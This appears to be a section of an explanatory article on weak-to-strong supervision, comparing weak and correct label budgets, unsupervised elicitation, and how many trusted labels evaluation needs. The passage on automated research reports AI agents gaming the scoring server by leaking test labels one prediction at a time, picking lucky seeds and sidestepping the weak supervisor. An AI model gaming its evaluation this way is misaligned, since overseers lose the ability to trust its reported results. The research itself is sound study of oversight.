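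Li and Cai find a crossover of the same form for linear students with Gaussian inputs. They compare a developer who uses n correct labels to choose how much weight each weak supervisor gets with one who trains on those n labels directly. The supervisors stop helping at roughly

n ≈ σ²·(d_eff − d_N)/R,

where σ² is the noise in the correct labels, d_eff is the effective dimension of the concept in the student's features, d_N counts the unknowns about the supervisors, and R is the error that remains under the best weighting. They point out that the developer cannot observe R. The same goes for b in the simpler model, so correct labels are also necessary for working out how many weak ones to buy.

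### An experiment with prices

Under the break-even rule, the best purchase is never a mixture of weak and correct labels, and it doesn't depend on the size of the budget. Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested both points in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They priced correct labels at $1 each and weak ones at $0.10, in an imaginary currency. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small language model fine-tuned on 8,000 correct labels for each task. They used LoRA to train the student, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels and then on correct ones.

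Averaged over five yes/no language tasks, the best mix of labels depended on the budget. With $64 or less, student models did best on weak labels alone. At $256 and $512, many weak labels followed by some correct ones worked better than either kind alone. From $1,024 up, buying only correct labels worked best. Mallen and Belrose's explanation for the middle range is that weak labels improve the model until it has learned most of what it can from them, after which money is better spent on correct labels.

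The next table gives the best accuracy at each budget for three of the tasks. The third column shows results with two weakly labelled examples added to every prompt, before and during fine-tuning.

| Budget | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a two-example prompt | Weak share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
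| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

Weak labels are so cheap that making them 90% of the labels on a $257 budget costs only about $120, and making them 30% on a $1,025 budget costs about $40 (own calculation). Spending on weak labels did not grow with the budget, which is what one would expect if the weak model's mistakes were systematic. The budgets and mixtures tested were too far apart to check the formula more closely.

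The prompt improved results by up to 5 percentage points at the same budget. It made little difference whether the prompt's examples had weak or correct labels, but the quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a great deal. The examples probably indicate the task, which takes very little information. Prompting without fine-tuning was the best option at $5, but it stayed at 58% at every budget. Another variant used the correct labels for the examples the student was least certain about after weak training, and gained 2 points at $257. The confidence term that had helped Burns and colleagues so much made no useful difference here.

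The budgets don't include the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak model. At $1 each, those labels would have cost $8,000, more than nearly every budget tested. Leaving them out is reasonable if the weak model stands in for a cheap human reviewer, but a developer who has to train the weak model should count them.

### Larger models need smaller budgets

Mallen and Belrose repeated the comparison on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Training on 256 or even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but it brought out most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with 10 examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. OpenAI had already trained that model to answer questions, and the service may also have helped, so size isn't the only possible reason for the result.

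In the simple model, a better representation reduces V and therefore N₀, which lowers all the budget thresholds. The dollar figures from 2024 are therefore mainly of historical interest. A current model that represents a task well may need so few labels that a developer should buy only correct ones from the start. No one appears to have published a repeat of the price experiment on models from 2026, so this is an extrapolation from three models.

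Newer work has focused on which weak labels to use rather than how many. *Trust Functions* scores each weak label and discards the least trustworthy. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the remaining labels matched, and sometimes beat, students trained on correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps the student's own answers to questions the student seems able to answer and uses weak labels for the rest. Both methods make each weak label worth more than its accuracy suggests, which would justify paying more for it.

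### Buying no labels

If the student's own answers are often better than the weak labels, a developer might do without labels altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tune a model on labels that it generates itself. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels with a high score:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

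The algorithm measures mutual predictability by hiding each label in turn, showing the model all the others in a prompt, and recording the log probability the model gives to the hidden one. The sum is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model can pick up from examples. Giving every example the same label would also score well, so the second term counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem that are both marked correct. The search begins with about eight random labels and adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps every change that improves the score, and occasionally one that doesn't, so that it can escape a bad start.

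The table compares the results with training or prompting on correct labels and on labels from GPT-4o.

| Task | Correct labels | Model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution right? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Is this claim true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

On a fourth task, judging which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and harmless, the model's own labels led to 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for labels from human annotators. In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. An earlier version of the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*,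 used the smaller Haiku 3.5 and reported that the method outperformed human supervision.

Labels with random mistakes did clearly worse than the model's own labels, even at the same accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model's labels fit its understanding of the task better. This is further evidence that a label's usefulness doesn't depend on accuracy alone.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical interpretation of such methods, in which the most coherent labels are those with the shortest description under the pre-trained model. In terms of the earlier list, ICM picks the candidate that the model ranks first, so reaching a concept further down takes labels. Wen and colleagues constructed a case where ICM had to fail by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than chance.

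Some of ICM's success comes from easy benchmarks. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used much simpler methods, such as feeding a model's predictions back to it as examples, and did nearly as well as with correct labels on several of the same datasets. On the chatbot task, a prompt with one randomly labelled example came within a point of prompts with correct labels. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. Its labels on the chatbot task reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46%, and a developer without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop.

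With more than ten times as much training data, accuracy from training on correct labels rose by about 10 points, while the unsupervised methods gained less, gained nothing or collapsed. So on these tasks the first couple of thousand correct labels may add little that the model couldn't supply itself, and later ones add more.

### When consistency selects the wrong concept

Suppose the model can predict a typical label with 90% probability when the labels follow the truth and with 95% when they follow what most people believe. Each example then raises the score of the popular belief relative to the truth by about 0.054 nats. Over 2,000 examples, the difference is 108 nats (own calculation), so a larger unlabelled dataset makes the wrong choice more certain.

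*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods on datasets with such rivals. In one, the task was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and the researchers added a distracting feature to one solution at random. When the prompt said that a character agreed with a solution, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another dataset, each statement had labels for both factual correctness and political leaning. Nearly every method classified statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct.

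Canavan and colleagues' test closest to the code-review example used sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75 on the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. Real code is probably unbalanced in the same way. The team tested prompts and probes but not fine-tuning, which might do better. Combining many probes and adding correct labels from an easier task each helped in some cases, but not reliably.

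### Automated research on weak supervision

The highest PGR so far among the experiments described here comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which worked in parallel and shared their findings. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

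Several of the agents' methods combine the weak labels with the student's own estimates. One, with a PGR of 0.93, first finds a direction in the student's activations along which opposite claims get opposite answers. It then uses the weak labels to decide which end of the direction means "better", which takes only a few dozen labels, and gives more weight to examples on which the direction and the weak label agree. Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how often the weak supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example and combines its labels with the student's initial preferences by Bayes' rule.

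The students were not supposed to train on true labels, but the search for methods depended on those labels. After each attempt, the agents sent their predictions to a server, which compared them with the true labels and returned the PGR. A score on 1,000 test examples can take 1,001 values, so each submission could reveal up to 10 bits about the answers (own calculation), and submissions were unlimited. A developer who copied this procedure would need fewer training labels but would still need a trusted test set.

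The agents also exploited the scoring. Some recovered individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Others retrained repeatedly with new random seeds and picked the best run. On the maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

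The researchers tested two of the methods on new datasets. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code, where the student's initial predictions were much weaker.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The trial used the method based on Bayes' rule, according to the full account, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute the result to the production model's initial preferences, which were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B, and think letting it reason first might work better.

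### Labels for checking the result

Labels that surface a concept can be wrong, or even absent, but the developer also needs labels to find out whether the right concept has surfaced. To estimate an accuracy a to within t, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 1.96²·a(1 − a)/t²

correct labels on random examples. For an accuracy near 90% and a margin of 5 points, that is 138, or about 140. For a margin of 1 point it is about 3,500. The number doesn't depend on the size of the model, the dimension d or the difficulty of learning the concept.

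Weak labels are a poor substitute for expert labels here, even when their mistakes are random. A student that is right 90% of the time agrees with the 70% accurate reviewer on 66% of snippets. Estimating accuracy from agreement magnifies the sampling error, so the same margin takes about 2,200 of the reviewer's labels. At $1 each, they cost about $2,200, compared with $1,380 for 138 expert labels at $10 each, although the reviewer was the cheaper choice for surfacing the concept. The developer must also know the reviewer's accuracy. A developer who believed it was 75% would conclude from the same 66% agreement that the student was right only 82% of the time (own calculation).

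A weak check that makes systematic mistakes can rank the wrong student higher. For example, a student that follows tidiness would score better on the reviewer's labels than one that follows security. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that AI judges' raw estimates of a model's accuracy are usually biased and that correcting them requires human-labelled data. Comparisons between models are even less reliable, because a judge may make different mistakes on each one.

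Correcting for a known bias without true labels can make results worse. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), adjusting for a judge's preference for longer answers helped when the true ranking didn't also favour them. When it did, as in a set of news summaries, the adjustment reduced the share of the best candidates recovered from 0.52 to 0.43. AI judges can reduce the number of trusted labels needed, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve that number. A weak supervisor is usually no more accurate than the model, so using one as the judge could at best cut the 140 labels to about 70.

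Which snippets get trusted labels matters as much as how many do. If only 1% of snippets are insecure, a random sample of 140 will include one or two insecure ones on average, and a model that approves everything will appear about 99% accurate. The developer should sample separately from the snippets the model approves and those it flags. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the approved snippets are insecure, the developer needs to check about 300 of them and find no flaws (own calculation).

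A developer who already suspects a rival concept needs far fewer labels. In the earlier example, security and tidiness disagree on 25 of every 100 snippets. If the student follows one of the two concepts on 90% of those snippets, the developer can identify which one 99% of the time from five expert labels on such snippets (own calculation). With random snippets, the developer would need about four times as many labels.

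Reusing a test set to pick the best model also tends to overstate that model's accuracy. If a developer trains 100 students that are all 90% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, and tests them on the same 140 labels, the highest score will typically be about 96% (own calculation). The developer can use one set of trusted labels to choose among methods, but should keep another for a single final measurement.

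### Where nobody can supply a trusted label

For tasks beyond human skill, there may be no trusted labels. In the blog-post task, the five human annotators were right 60% of the time on test examples, while the model was right about 80% of the time. Wen and colleagues could tell that the model was more accurate because the bloggers had stated their gender. Without that record, the annotators' disagreement with the model would not have shown whether the model was better at the task or had learned something else.

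Developers can also look for labels outside code review. Some arrive late, as when an attacker exploits a flaw that a reviewer missed. Engineers can create others by deliberately inserting flaws, because they then know where each flaw is even if nobody could have found it by reading the code. Both kinds of label can test for specific failures, but inserted flaws may be easier to recognise than natural ones, and late labels cover only the flaws that somebody eventually discovers.

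Labels can also come from easier problems. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it on the computer commands. With Llama 3.1 70B, it scored 0.87 at telling safe sequences from malicious ones, better than any method that learned from the unbalanced commands. With the 8B model, it scored only 0.67. Finding this difference required true labels for the commands.

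A developer without such labels can still surface several candidate concepts and compare their answers. Disagreement shows where expert time would be most useful, but agreement is weaker evidence because every candidate may follow the same human belief. Canavan and colleagues warn that an inadequate method could then fail without anyone noticing, and recommend testing methods beforehand on datasets that contain the rivals and imbalances expected in real use. Such tests can rule out a bad method but can't measure a method's accuracy on problems nobody can check, so its answers there remain unverified.
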